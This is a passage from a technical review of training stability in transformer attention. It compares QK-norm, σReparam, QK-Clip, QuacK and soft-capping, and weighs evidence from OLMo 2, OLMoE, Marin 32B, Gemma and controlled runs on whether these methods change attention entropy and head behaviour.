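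They also proved how low the entropy can go for a given size of logits. It is lowest when one token's logit exceeds all the others by a gap $g$ and the others are equal. If $p$ is the total weight on those other tokens in a sequence of $T$ tokens, the bound is

$$H_i \geq g\,p - \ln(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{T-1}{T-1+e^{g}}, \qquad g = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{T}{T-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ limits the length of one query's vector of logits. It depends on the inputs and on the spectral norm of the combined query and key weights, which is the most that this matrix can stretch any vector. The minimum falls very quickly as $\sigma$ grows. With 1,024 tokens, for which the highest possible entropy is 6.93, the formula gives:

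| $\sigma$ | Lowest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.43 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.00004 |

Even moderate growth in the weights therefore makes collapse possible but not inevitable, since large logits that are nearly equal still give high entropy.

To prevent collapse, Zhai and colleagues introduced σReparam, which rewrites each weight matrix $W$ as

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\,W$$

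Here $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm of $W$, which is estimated during training by repeated multiplication, with little compute, and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. Dividing by $\sigma(W)$ fixes the most the matrix can stretch any vector at 1, and multiplying by $\gamma$ lets training adjust that maximum. The network can still represent everything it could before, but $\gamma$ alone now controls the overall size of each matrix.

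Unlike QK-norm, σReparam does not normalise each token's query and key, so a head can still use key length to rank tokens. If σReparam is enough to stabilise training, removing differences in key length is not essential for stability.

In image classification, Zhai and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. Seven of the eight diverged with the standard recipe. All eight converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%, when they used σReparam in all the linear layers and removed the usual LayerNorm before each sublayer.

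The translation results are more mixed. The table covers encoder-decoder models with the given number of layers in each half, trained from three random starts. Post-LN applies LayerNorm after each sublayer, and DeepNorm also rescales the residual connections.

| Model | Layers | Diverged without σReparam | Diverged with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | 18 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Post-LN | 50 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
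| Post-LN | 100 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepNorm | 100 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the 18-layer model, entropy collapsed although gradients did not vanish, so vanishing gradients can't explain that failure. The deeper post-LN models had both entropy collapse and vanishing gradients. In the 50-layer DeepNorm models, no run diverged with or without σReparam, but σReparam lowered the average test score from 29.2 to 28.3 BLEU.

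These experiments show that σReparam, a single change to the weights, can prevent both entropy collapse and divergence. But σReparam also changes how quickly the weight matrices grow, so the experiments can't establish that it prevents divergence by preventing collapse. In self-supervised image training, Zhai and colleagues also found a separate instability that began with large gradients in the early layers. Freezing the layer that turns image patches into vectors protected against those gradients but not against entropy collapse, so a run can fail in more than one way.

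Zhai and colleagues tried to induce collapse directly. They trained an image model normally until a chosen epoch (one pass through the training data), then cut the temperature of all the attention logits from 1 to 0.1. This multiplied the logits by ten without changing any weights. They also tracked the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. When this curvature exceeds a threshold, in this case 38 divided by the learning rate, each step tends to overshoot and training becomes unstable.

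Cutting the temperature at epoch 10, during warm-up, brought the entropy in the first layer close to zero. The curvature crossed the threshold and training became unstable. The same cut at epoch 50 reduced entropy less. The curvature stayed below the threshold and the model recovered, though its final accuracy was lower than that of a model trained without the cut. At epoch 10, temperatures below 0.15 caused instability, while those above 0.16 allowed recovery. Raising the temperature to 100 hurt performance but did not destabilise the model, so a sudden change in temperature was not enough on its own to cause the failure.

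This is good evidence that a sudden drop in temperature can break a training run, but I don't think it isolates entropy as the cause. Multiplying the logits by ten also makes them ten times as sensitive to changes in the queries or keys. For the same attention weights, the gradient passing back through the logits is ten times as large, and part of the curvature is a hundred times as large. The intervention therefore changed the size of the updates and the shape of the loss as well as the entropy. Zhai and colleagues themselves write that it is unclear whether entropy collapse and instability are causally related.

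### Logits can keep growing under QK-norm

With QK-norm, a model can't enlarge its logits by lengthening the raw queries and keys, but it can still do so through the learned gains. *QK-Normed MLA* reports harmless growth of this kind in a model with 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The model's largest logit rose early in training, then rose more slowly, and eventually levelled off.

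*QK-Normed MLA* attributes the rise to the gains, using an algebraic argument. Normalisation fixes the root mean square of each vector before the gain is applied, so the gains are the only remaining parameters that directly set its scale. But a logit also rises when the query and key become more closely aligned, even if the gains do not change. Larger gains plausibly explain the plateau curve, but confirming this would require measuring the gains and the cosines between queries and keys.

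More direct evidence comes from a different kind of model. In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) describe transformers that predict missing labels in a table from its labelled rows. During development, they had trouble with the learned factors that scale the attention logits. In a run without QK-norm, the query and key weights grew, and then the gradients and the loss rose abruptly. In a run with QK-norm, the gains and an additional learned scale on each query channel kept growing in the first layer of the part of the network that compares rows. The gradients rose only later and the loss stayed almost flat, so monitoring the loss alone would have missed the problem.

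Qu and colleagues removed both the gains and the additional query scale. The released models use QK-norm without gains and give each head one learned coefficient, which also scales the logits with the length of the table. Weight decay pulls this coefficient towards zero at every step. The gains and the query scale multiply each other, so their growth can compound. Because Qu and colleagues removed both together, the result does not show that ordinary gains alone would have caused trouble.

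The single coefficient can still grow large. When Qu and colleagues trained regression models in BF16, a less precise number format than FP16, the coefficient's average value in the first row-comparing layer grew to about 30 times its FP16 value, and predictions got worse. They therefore used FP16 for the first stage of training. QK-norm removes one way for attention to become extremely sharp, but whether it stays under control depends on the remaining scales.

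They suggest that sharp attention leads to instability by making a head's output larger. When a head spreads its attention over many tokens, their value vectors partly cancel. For example, the average of 100 vectors of length 1 in unrelated directions has a length of about 0.1. If the head puts all its weight on one of them, its output has a length of 1. In these models, the head adds that output directly to the running sum that later layers read. If a larger contribution lowers the loss, training sharpens the attention further, which makes the output larger still.

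Qu and colleagues normalised the attention output before adding it to the running sum, which does not directly change the attention weights. This stabilised their development runs, but it lowered accuracy in short tests and they did not keep it. The result comes closer than the temperature experiment to separating low entropy from failure, because a head could still attend as sharply as before. If sharp attention alone made training fail, normalising the output should not have helped. However, normalising might also have removed the reward for sharpening and so raised the entropy indirectly, which can't be ruled out without the entropy of those runs.

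### Is it necessary to normalise queries and keys?

If extreme logits are the main problem, it should be possible to control them without removing each token's own query and key length. The Kimi Team did this in a model with one trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The team used Muon, an optimiser that learns efficiently from each token. According to *QK Clip*, a post on the method, the largest logits had exploded when the developers scaled Muon up to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

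Their remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit $S_{\max}$ in each head after a training step. If it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the method multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by

$$\sqrt{\tau / S_{\max}}$$

Together the two factors multiply every logit in the head by $\tau / S_{\max}$. With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, each set of weights shrinks by half and each logit by three quarters.

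| Logit before | After QK-Clip | After soft-capping at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 50 | 96.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 76.2 |

When QK-Clip acts, it only changes the temperature of the whole head, so it preserves the ranking of the tokens and the relative lengths of their keys. Soft-capping squeezes the top logits together. QK-Clip also shrinks the weights that produced the large logits, whereas soft-capping doesn't stop those weights from growing. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the technical report, reports that the team considered soft-capping insufficient because the dot products can still become excessive before the cap is applied.

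QK-Clip also allows extremely low entropy. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) reports that the Kimi Team used thresholds of 30 and 100. A token with a logit of 30 gets practically all the weight even against a million tokens with logits of zero. If near-zero entropy in some heads were enough to ruin training, a threshold this high would offer little protection. The success of Kimi K2 therefore fits better with the idea that the size of the logits and weights matters. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the threshold doesn't show how often heads actually put nearly all their weight on one token. The Kimi Team also states that QK-Clip maintained performance on downstream tasks, but this is the developer's own claim.

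In smaller comparisons, QK-Clip was less robust than QK-norm. *QK-Normed MLA* compared the two in 400-million-parameter models with the same architecture, data and training budget. Both models used multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing a compressed vector for each token instead of its full keys and values. The model with QK-norm had a lower training loss throughout and a higher average score on downstream tasks (46.33, against 44.75 with QK-Clip). When the learning rate was ten times as high, the QK-Clip run diverged at step 884 after a rapid rise in its largest logit, while the QK-norm run remained stable.

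One reason may be that QK-Clip acts only after a step has made the logits too large. Anson and Aitchison argue that stability depends on how much the logits change at each step, not only on how large they are. For small updates $\Delta Q$ and $\Delta K$ to the matrices of queries and keys, the logits change by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{Q\,(\Delta K)^\top + (\Delta Q)\,K^\top}{\sqrt{d}}$$

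If the key weights double in size, the same step in the query weights changes the logits twice as much, and the same is true with queries and keys swapped. Anson and Aitchison's method, QuacK, compensates by adjusting the learning rates separately for each head. When the key weights double, it halves the learning rate of the query weights, and it adjusts the learning rate of the key weights in the same way when the query weights grow. QuacK doesn't normalise the queries and keys, so their lengths can still vary between tokens.

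The experiments used models with about 1 billion parameters, based on the Qwen3 architecture, at three learning rates. At the highest, 0.03, the standard model and QK-Clip were both unstable. Lowering the learning rate of only the query and key weights by a constant factor made the standard model fully stable, although QuacK reached a better loss. QK-norm still did slightly better than QuacK in standard multi-head attention. At the lowest learning rate, 0.0003, all the methods performed about equally well, with QK-norm marginally ahead.

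So normalisation is not necessary for stability, at least in these runs. The runs were short, at 5,000 steps and about 1 billion tokens, a limitation Anson and Aitchison acknowledge. Wortsman and colleagues trained for 20 times as many steps. The runs also don't prove that how fast the logits change matters more than how large they are. In the one head for which Anson and Aitchison plot the logits, controlling the learning rate limited both the largest logit and the changes in the logits, so either effect could have kept training stable.

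Anson and Aitchison proposed QuacK partly because they considered QK-norm unsuitable for MLA, which avoids storing the full keys that QK-norm seemed to require. *QK-Normed MLA* later showed that MLA can use QK-norm by storing one extra number per token for each group of heads that shares keys. This gives the same result as using the full keys, apart from rounding, and slows text generation by less than 2%.

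QuacK and QK-Clip provide much of QK-norm's added stability while leaving each key's length free to affect the ranking, which makes it harder to treat that stability as evidence about attention patterns. But these alternatives also affect entropy. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) reports that the relative learning speed of a head's query-key weights and its value-output weights determines how sharp its attention becomes. The query and key weights control where the head attends, and the value and output weights control what it does with the information. To separate the two, the study fixed the share of attention on the informative tokens, trained only the value and output weights, and then measured how much the loss would change if that share rose by 0.005. In some cases the benefit of further sharpening faded early, and attention tended to settle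 with, for example, 40% of its weight on those tokens. In others the benefit persisted and attention kept sharpening.

A lower learning rate for the query and key weights might therefore make attention more diffuse even in a run that was never at risk of failing. Anson and Aitchison did not set out to measure entropy, so we don't know whether QuacK has this effect. If it does, two stabilisers could raise entropy for reasons largely unrelated to preventing collapse, and only one of them would restrict how a head can rank its tokens.

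## What did the OLMo 2 ablations and similar QK-norm runs measure?

Developers often decide whether to use QK-norm by running an ablation, in which they train a model with and without it and compare the results. A careful ablation keeps everything else the same, so it could also show how QK-norm changes attention. But the developers mostly wanted to know whether training would stay stable, so they recorded the loss and gradient size.

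### OLMo 2 changed two things at once

The Allen Institute for AI redesigned its open language model after trouble training an earlier version, OLMo-0424. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with the gradient norm, the overall length of the gradient at each training step. The norm spiked suddenly, and the larger spikes often came just before spikes in the loss. It also rose slowly over the whole run, and the spikes became more frequent as it rose.

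To compare runs, Walsh and colleagues defined a spike score, the percentage of values in a series that lie at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 values. A score of 0.1 means that one value in a thousand is that extreme.

The ablation that includes QK-norm also moves the model's other normalisation layers. OLMo-0424 normalises what goes into each attention and feed-forward sublayer:

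$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(h))$$

OLMo 2 normalises what comes out:

$$h = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(x)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{MLP}(h))$$

The spike score of the gradient norm fell from 0.108 to 0.069 when the normalisation was moved and QK-norm was added. That would be a drop from about 108 extreme values to about 69 over 100,000 steps. The gradient norm also grew less over the run. Walsh and colleagues don't give the model size, the number of tokens or any difference in loss for this ablation.

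They write that neither change gave good results in isolation, but they report no scores for the separate runs. Separating the two effects would take four scores, and only two are available:

| Gradient spike score | Without QK-norm | With QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised sublayer inputs | 0.108 | not reported |
| Normalised sublayer outputs | not reported | 0.069 |

So the fall of 0.039 can't be credited to QK-norm. If neither change helps alone, most of the benefit comes from combining them, and the formulas provide a plausible explanation. OLMo 2 doesn't normalise the attention layer's input, so the length of $x$ depends on the running sum of earlier layers. If $x$ doubles in length, every query and key doubles too, and the logits quadruple. QK-norm cancels this growth. The same reasoning would explain why Bertsch and colleagues' models diverged when they had normalised outputs but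 no QK-norm.

This also limits how far a finding about attention in OLMo 2 would carry over to other models. OLMo 2 does not normalise the attention input, as some other models do, so the length of a raw key depends partly on the length of the running sum. A longer running sum scales the keys of all heads by the same factor, and layerwise QK-norm removes that factor.

Some of the other stability changes had larger measured effects, although the baselines differ. Walsh and colleagues tested a new initialisation on a run they had deliberately made unstable, mainly by shortening the warm-up, and the spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03. When they stopped applying weight decay to the token embeddings, the score fell from 0.16 to 0.092.

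### Why the released OLMo models are a poor comparison

Anyone can download OLMo-0424 and OLMo 2 and compare their attention directly. But the models differ in many ways besides QK-norm:

| | OLMo-0424 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Entries clipped at 8 | QK-norm |
| Values | Entries clipped at 8 | No clipping |
| Other normalisation | LayerNorm without learned parameters, on inputs | RMSNorm, on outputs |
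| Initial weights | Smaller in later layers | Standard deviation of 0.02 throughout |
| RoPE base | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Z-loss | No | Yes |
| Weight decay on embeddings | Yes | No |
| Epsilon in the AdamW optimiser | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-8}$ |

Z-loss is a penalty that keeps the model's output logits from growing too large. Walsh and colleagues give its weight as $10^{-5}$ in one place and $10^{-4}$ in another. The tokeniser and training data also changed. The new data leave out documents with long repeated sequences, which Walsh and colleagues had often found in batches where the gradient spiked.

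The new RoPE base makes attention especially hard to compare. RoPE (rotary positional embedding) rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position, so the logit depends on how far apart two tokens are. A larger base slows most of these rotations, so if heads in OLMo 2 attended to more distant tokens, the new base could be the reason.

OLMo-0424 also had a stabiliser, which clipped every query and key entry at 8. With a head dimension of 128, this limits the length of a query or key to $8\sqrt{128}$, or about 91, and a logit to $64\sqrt{128}$, or about 724. That is much looser than the limit of 11.3 for headwise QK-norm with a gain of one, but well below 10,000, the level above which all of Wortsman and colleagues' runs diverged. Unlike QK-norm, clipping lets a key's length vary freely until one of its entries reaches 8. Comparing the two released models therefore means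 comparing two kinds of limit, without an unrestricted baseline.

### Ablations that switch only QK-norm

*OLMoE* (2024) describes a cleaner test. OLMoE-1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Its developers trained one model with QK-norm and one without. Both models used the same LayerNorm, without learned parameters, elsewhere in the network. The model with QK-norm was somewhat more stable and performed somewhat better.

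They repeated the comparison with RMSNorm in case QK-norm helped only with that type of LayerNorm. QK-norm again slightly lowered training loss, and it prevented one large spike in the gradient norm. It also reduced training speed by almost 10%, which they accepted.

*OLMoE* therefore attributes a benefit to QK-norm alone, whereas Walsh and colleagues did not get good results from using it alone. The baselines may explain the difference. If the OLMo 2 ablation started from a model that still clipped its queries and keys, QK-norm had less to fix, but Walsh and colleagues don't say whether it did. The evidence from *OLMoE* is also thin because it rests partly on a single spike, which could be due to chance. Walsh and colleagues found that the same repeated text could trigger a spike with one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle.

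Walsh and colleagues cite Chameleon, a 2024 model of text and images, as a precedent for normalising sublayer outputs, and the Gemma 3 developers cite it for QK-norm.

The most precise figures for QK-norm alone come from Grigorev, who tested it in a model with 70 million parameters before training the larger IMU-1. The small model has 8 layers with 12 heads each, and he trained it on about 1.4 billion tokens. Each of the first four changes below is the only difference from the baseline:

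| Change | Training loss | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.247 | |
| QK-norm | 3.227 | −0.020 |
| Mixing in values from the first layer | 3.234 | −0.013 |
| Scaling down normalised vectors in deeper layers | 3.235 | −0.012 |
| A learned gate on each head's output | 3.245 | −0.002 |
| All four | 3.194 | −0.053 |

QK-norm helped more than any other single change, but it lowered the loss by only about 0.6%. Grigorev doesn't report how much the loss varies between random starts. In his comparison of optimisers, the baseline loss is 3.297 instead of 3.247, and the loss with all four changes is 3.250 instead of 3.194. These gaps of 0.050 and 0.056 are more than twice as large as the effect of QK-norm. They could be variation between runs, or they could come from a difference in settings that he doesn't mention.

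For the 430-million-parameter IMU-1 itself, Grigorev compared only a model with all four changes and a model with none, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of QK-norm. The final losses were 2.328 with the changes and 2.438 without them.

Grigorev's formula for QK-norm multiplies the dot product of the normalised vectors by a learned number that starts at 1, and doesn't divide by $\sqrt{d_h}$. With the small model's head dimension of 64, logits could be as large as 64 at the start of training, compared with 8 after the usual division. If his code follows the formula, QK-norm also made attention much sharper at the start than the usual version would, and the lower loss could depend partly on that starting temperature.

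Grigorev also measured the kurtosis of the activations, which is high when a few values are far more extreme than the rest. QK-norm lowered it substantially in every layer. This drop is little evidence that attention patterns changed, because kurtosis can fall when a few extreme channels shrink while every head continues to attend to the same tokens.

Gradient norms have a similar limitation, for a reason that Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HybridNorm*, make explicit. They derived bounds on the gradients inside an attention layer with normalised inputs. Let $S$ be the layer's output and let $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ be the query, key, value and output weights. Without QK-norm,

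$$\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\| = \mathcal{O}\left(\|W_K\| \, \|W_V\| \, \|W_O\|\right)$$

and with QK-norm,

$$\left\|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_Q}\right\| = \mathcal{O}\left(\|W_V\| \, \|W_O\|\right)$$

The same holds with queries and keys swapped, so without QK-norm, growth in one matrix can speed up growth in the other. With QK-norm, the two bounds no longer depend on either matrix's size. We should therefore expect QK-norm to make gradients calmer whether or not the heads learn to attend differently, and a calmer gradient norm is weak evidence for either answer. (Zhuo and colleagues' own method also normalises the values and moves other normalisation layers, so its better benchmark scores don't isolate QK-norm.)

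### Marin 32B: adding QK-norm in the middle of a run

In 2025 Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with an architecture like Llama 3's, which has no QK-norm. The team knew about QK-norm but thought the model didn't need it, because an 8-billion-parameter model and trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had been stable. Marin's retrospective on the run describes what went wrong.

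For about 70,000 steps, the loss spiked more often than it had in the smaller model, but it recovered quickly each time. The team tried several remedies that didn't change the architecture. At around step 56,400, it tightened the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2, roughly the norm of a typical step, but the spikes continued. The team had noticed that unusually large weight updates always preceded the spikes, so at around step 72,200 it began to shrink any update more than two standard deviations larger than the recent average. It also skipped some suspicious updates. These measures may have made the spikes milder, but didn't stop them. The team also accidentally switched off the update limit for a few thousand steps before step 80,000, which may have made the instability worse.

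Around step 80,000, after 2.68 trillion tokens, the loss spiked and then settled at a higher level than before. Skipping the step that caused the spike didn't help. The team then rebuilt the optimiser's internal state from the last good checkpoint, which kept the gradients stable for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. The team also tried the Muon optimiser. That run looked promising at first, but it spiked slightly later and its loss eventually began to climb.

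Finally, the team went back to the checkpoint from step 80,000 and added QK-norm. It kept the other weights and the optimiser's state, and warmed up the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. The new architecture followed Qwen 3 in using headwise QK-norm, which restricts key lengths more than OLMo 2's layerwise form does.

The loss jumped immediately. Marin doesn't give the size of the jump, and Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) calls it a "brief loss bump". The loss took about 10 billion tokens to recover according to the retrospective, but 6.5 billion according to Marin's earlier notes. According to those notes, the loss first fell below its eventual level because the learning rate was still low, then settled slightly lower than before the switch.

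The spikes disappeared for the remaining 2.68 trillion tokens of the main training phase. Much later, near step 190,000, the training loss shifted again while the validation loss stayed the same. Marin attributed this to poorly shuffled data, and the shift didn't recur with a better shuffle.

This is good evidence that QK-norm stopped the spikes, because several alternatives had failed from the same checkpoint. The restart also repeated the learning-rate warm-up, but this is unlikely to explain the result, since the Muon run had a warm-up too and still failed, and the run with QK-norm remained stable long after its warm-up ended. Marin inferred from the success of QK-norm that the problem lay in the attention layers, but its published accounts contain no measurements of attention logits or entropy. Marin also notes that the Llama 3 team trained much larger models without QK-norm, so different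 training settings might have been enough.

### Did Marin's attention heads survive the switch?

Marin writes that the switch preserved what the embeddings and feed-forward layers had learned, while the attention heads relearned. The quick recovery might instead mean that the heads kept their functions and only had to adjust. Marin didn't examine the heads, so it is unclear how much we can infer from the speed of the recovery.

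We can work out what happens to a head at the moment of the switch. With a gain of one, headwise QK-norm multiplies each logit by

$$\frac{d}{\|q_i\| \, \|k_j\|}$$

Marin's heads are 128-dimensional. If a query and a key both have length 40, this factor is 0.08, and a logit of 42 drops to 3.4. A very sharp head would suddenly attend much more broadly, and keys of different lengths could also change rank. But the angle between each query and key stays the same, so a head that relies mainly on direction would keep weaker versions of its preferences.

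The gains can't have restored the old sharpness within ten billion tokens, which is only about 300 of Marin's training steps. To bring the logit of 3.4 back to 42, the query and key gains would each need to be about 3.5. The AdamW optimiser changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in one step, and Marin's peak learning rate was 0.0007. If the learning rate rose steadily from zero during the warm-up, gains that started at 1 would have reached only about 1.03 after 300 steps. Even at the peak learning rate throughout, they would have reached only about 1.2.

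So if the gains started at 1, as is usual, the model returned to its old loss while its logits were still small, at most about 12 after a steady warm-up. That suggests it didn't need very large logits to predict well, and it fits the idea that much of their earlier growth did nothing useful. But the heads could also have regained some sharpness by changing the directions of their queries and keys.

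The same estimated total movement of 0.03 is small for a gain of 1 but large for a query or key weight, since the weights in a model like OLMo 2 start with a standard deviation of 0.02. Actual movements are usually much smaller than this upper limit because successive updates partly cancel, but a head could still change what it attends to in 300 steps.

The recovery makes it unlikely that the model had to relearn everything its attention layers did, since 10 billion tokens is only about 0.4% of what it had already seen. But one head may have stopped computing something that another head then took over, and the loss would be much the same. The loss is also an average over all tokens. Suppose a head lowers the loss on one token in a hundred by 0.5. Losing that head would raise the average loss by only 0.005, which a small improvement elsewhere could offset.

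A direct test would compare the model just before the switch with the model after its recovery. Researchers could give both the same text and check whether each head still attends to the same tokens, then remove heads one at a time and compare how much the predictions worsen. The heads would be easier to match than in two separately trained models, because each head after the switch developed from the head in the same position before it. Google Open Source Blog reports that the project's weights, code and data recipes are public, which should make such a test easier to run.

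| Study | What changed | What the developers measured | Did they examine heads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | QK-norm and the position of the other normalisation layers, together | Growth and spikes of the gradient norm | No |
| *OLMoE* | QK-norm alone, tested with two types of normalisation elsewhere | Training loss, gradient norm, training speed | No |
| Grigorev | QK-norm alone, in a 70-million-parameter model | Training loss, activation kurtosis | No |
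| Marin | QK-norm added at step 80,000, with a new warm-up | Training loss, gradient norm, size of updates | No |

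## What is known about soft-capping in Gemma and in controlled runs?

For most of the QK-norm models, the developers published at least a loss or a gradient norm from runs with and without QK-norm. Google published no such comparison for soft-capping in Gemma 2. The evidence on soft-capping comes mainly from one controlled study of a small model and from what happened when software libraries ran Gemma 2 without its attention cap.

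### Gemma 2's two caps

*Gemma 2* covers soft-capping in a few lines. It says that the caps, 50 for attention logits and 30 for final logits, keep the logits within those limits, but it doesn't explain why that is useful or how the developers chose the numbers. By contrast, it says that they applied RMSNorm to the inputs and outputs of each sublayer to stabilise training. In the first version of the report, from June 2024, the developers wrote that they were following Gemini 1.5, an earlier Google model, so they may simply have inherited the caps.

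The report's ablations cover distillation, grouped-query attention, depth versus width, local attention window size and prompt formatting. None compares a model trained with soft-capping to one trained without it.

*Gemma explained* (Ji, 2024), on Google's developer blog, describes soft-capping as a way to stop the model from being overly confident about the next word. This fits the final cap, which acts on the scores of possible next words, but it doesn't explain the attention cap, because a head can put all its weight on one earlier token while the model still spreads probability over many possible next words.

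### Why Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are not a matched pair

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* announces the switch from soft-capping to QK-norm in one sentence, citing Dehghani and colleagues, Wortsman and colleagues, and the Chameleon team as inspiration. The first two groups showed that QK-norm was more stable than unmodified attention, which doesn't establish that it is better than soft-capping. The Gemma 3 ablations don't test the switch either. Speed may have been part of the reason, since common fast attention code could not apply the cap when Gemma 2 came out, whereas QK-norm acts before the dot product and leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. This is a guess, as the developers don't mention speed.

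The two generations also differ in many other ways. The table compares the largest models.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on attention logits | Soft-cap of 50 | QK-norm |
| Local layers per global layer | 1 | 5 |
| Window of local layers | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Context length | 8,192 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
| RoPE base in global layers | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Training target | The actual next token | A larger model's predicted probabilities |
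| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English | 14 trillion tokens, with images and more languages |
| Vocabulary | 256,000 entries | 262,000 entries, from a new tokeniser |

Some of these differences affect entropy directly. A head's entropy is highest when it spreads its weight evenly over its window, and this maximum is 8.32 for a window of 4,096 tokens but 6.93 for 1,024 tokens. On long texts, local heads in Gemma 3 therefore have a lower maximum entropy, regardless of QK-norm. Using texts shorter than 1,024 tokens would remove this problem but not the others.

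The Gemma 3 developers found that changing the share of local layers or the window size had little effect on perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. (A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) This suggests that the models are similar in quality, but it isn't evidence that their attention is similar.

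QK-norm could replace Gemma 2's cap on attention logits but not its cap on final logits, which QK-norm doesn't limit. According to the newsletter article *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, Gemma 4 still soft-caps its final logits, and the normalisation in its 31-billion-parameter version is very similar to that in Gemma 3 27B.

### A controlled comparison of soft-capping and QK-norm

The best evidence on soft-capping during training comes from *Methods of improving LLM training stability*, in which Rybakov and colleagues at NVIDIA compared soft-capping with QK-norm and several other stabilisers. Their model had 830 million parameters, 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. Like Wortsman and colleagues, they used high learning rates to make a small model fail. They trained each version at six learning rates from 0.006 to 0.08, with the same random seed for the initial weights.

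They then took the baseline and the five versions that had not diverged at a learning rate of 0.04, and trained them on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate of 0.0003. The last column gives the resulting perplexities, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.1.

| Method | Highest rate that converged | Next rate, which diverged | Perplexity at 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 0.008 | 11.19 |
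| All attention logits halved | 0.008 | 0.02 | |
| Clipped softmax | 0.008 | 0.02 | |
| σReparam | 0.02 | 0.04 | |
| LayerScale | 0.02 | 0.04 | |
| Soft-capping at 50 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 11.24 |
| QK-norm | 0.04 | 0.06 | 10.84 |
| QK-norm, with sublayer outputs also normalised | 0.04 | 0.06 | 10.87 |
| QK-norm and soft-capping | 0.06 | 0.08 | 11.00 |
| Queries, keys and values normalised, but not the attention input | 0.06 | 0.08 | 10.85 |

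Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1, while LayerScale multiplies each channel of a sublayer's output by a learned number. (One sentence in the paper gives 0.02 as the rate at which soft-capping diverged. This contradicts the paper's own table and a later sentence, and probably refers to halving the logits.)

Soft-capping and QK-norm appeared equally stable in these runs, but the tested learning rates were far apart, so the true limit for each method could lie anywhere between 0.04 and 0.06. The 1.5-fold increase in the usable learning rate from combining the two methods is therefore also approximate. One run per setting is also weak evidence, because a run close to its limit may succeed or fail by chance.

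Halving the logits helped much less than soft-capping. Halving changes the temperature by a fixed factor, so the logits can still grow enough to offset it, but they cannot grow past a cap. That soft-capping succeeded at a learning rate of 0.04 therefore suggests that limiting the logits matters more than softening attention in general.

At the ordinary learning rate, though, QK-norm lowered perplexity by about 3%, while soft-capping made no difference beyond the margin of error. If QK-norm helped only by limiting extreme logits, soft-capping should have helped about as much. So QK-norm probably did something more in these runs, though it needn't have changed what the heads compute. For example, it also changes the gradients of ordinary-sized logits, which a cap of 50 barely affects. Wortsman and colleagues saw no discernible benefit from QK-norm at low learning rates, but they trained on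 only about a fifteenth as many tokens.

Adding soft-capping to QK-norm raised perplexity from 10.84 to 11.00, which is slight evidence of harm. It is not obvious why the cap should matter. The heads have 64 dimensions, so if each head normalises its own queries and keys and the gains are 1, no logit can exceed 8, and a cap of 50 would reduce a logit of 8 only to 7.93. The gains would have to grow before the cap could have much effect. At a learning rate of 0.06 they could grow enough within a few hundred steps, since query and key gains of 2.5 each would allow logits of 50. If the model instead normalises all heads together, a logit could reach 128 from the start. Rybakov and colleagues don't specify which form they used or report the gains.

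They measured the size of the weights, inputs and outputs of the linear layers. In a run that diverged without any stabiliser, the combined output of the query, key and value projections was more than twice as large at step 1,000 as in a run that converged. Normalising the sublayer outputs as well as the queries and keys didn't raise the highest workable learning rate, so they concluded that the main cause of divergence lay in the queries and keys. They did not measure attention entropy or examine individual heads.

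### A newer pair of runs with a different cap

*An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) compares two closely matched runs, one with a cap on the covariance of queries and keys and one without. This cap differs from soft-capping, which applies a tanh to the logits. Both runs trained the smallest version of GPT-2 with the Muon optimiser, using the same data and learning-rate schedule. Without the cap, the loss began to rise slowly at around step 80,000 and reached 5.18 by step 120,000. With the cap, it stayed between 3.0 and 3.1 over the same steps.

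In the uncapped run, the gradient norm rose before the loss did. It was about 0.4 to 0.5 in both runs until step 56,000, but without the cap it then rose to 52 by step 64,000 and 886 by step 80,000, when the loss was only starting to increase.

This pair of models is unusually well suited to a study of attention heads. At step 50,000, both had trained on about 16 billion tokens and neither showed signs of failure, so differences between their heads would not simply reflect one model breaking down. The result would apply to this particular cap, but not necessarily to soft-capping in general.

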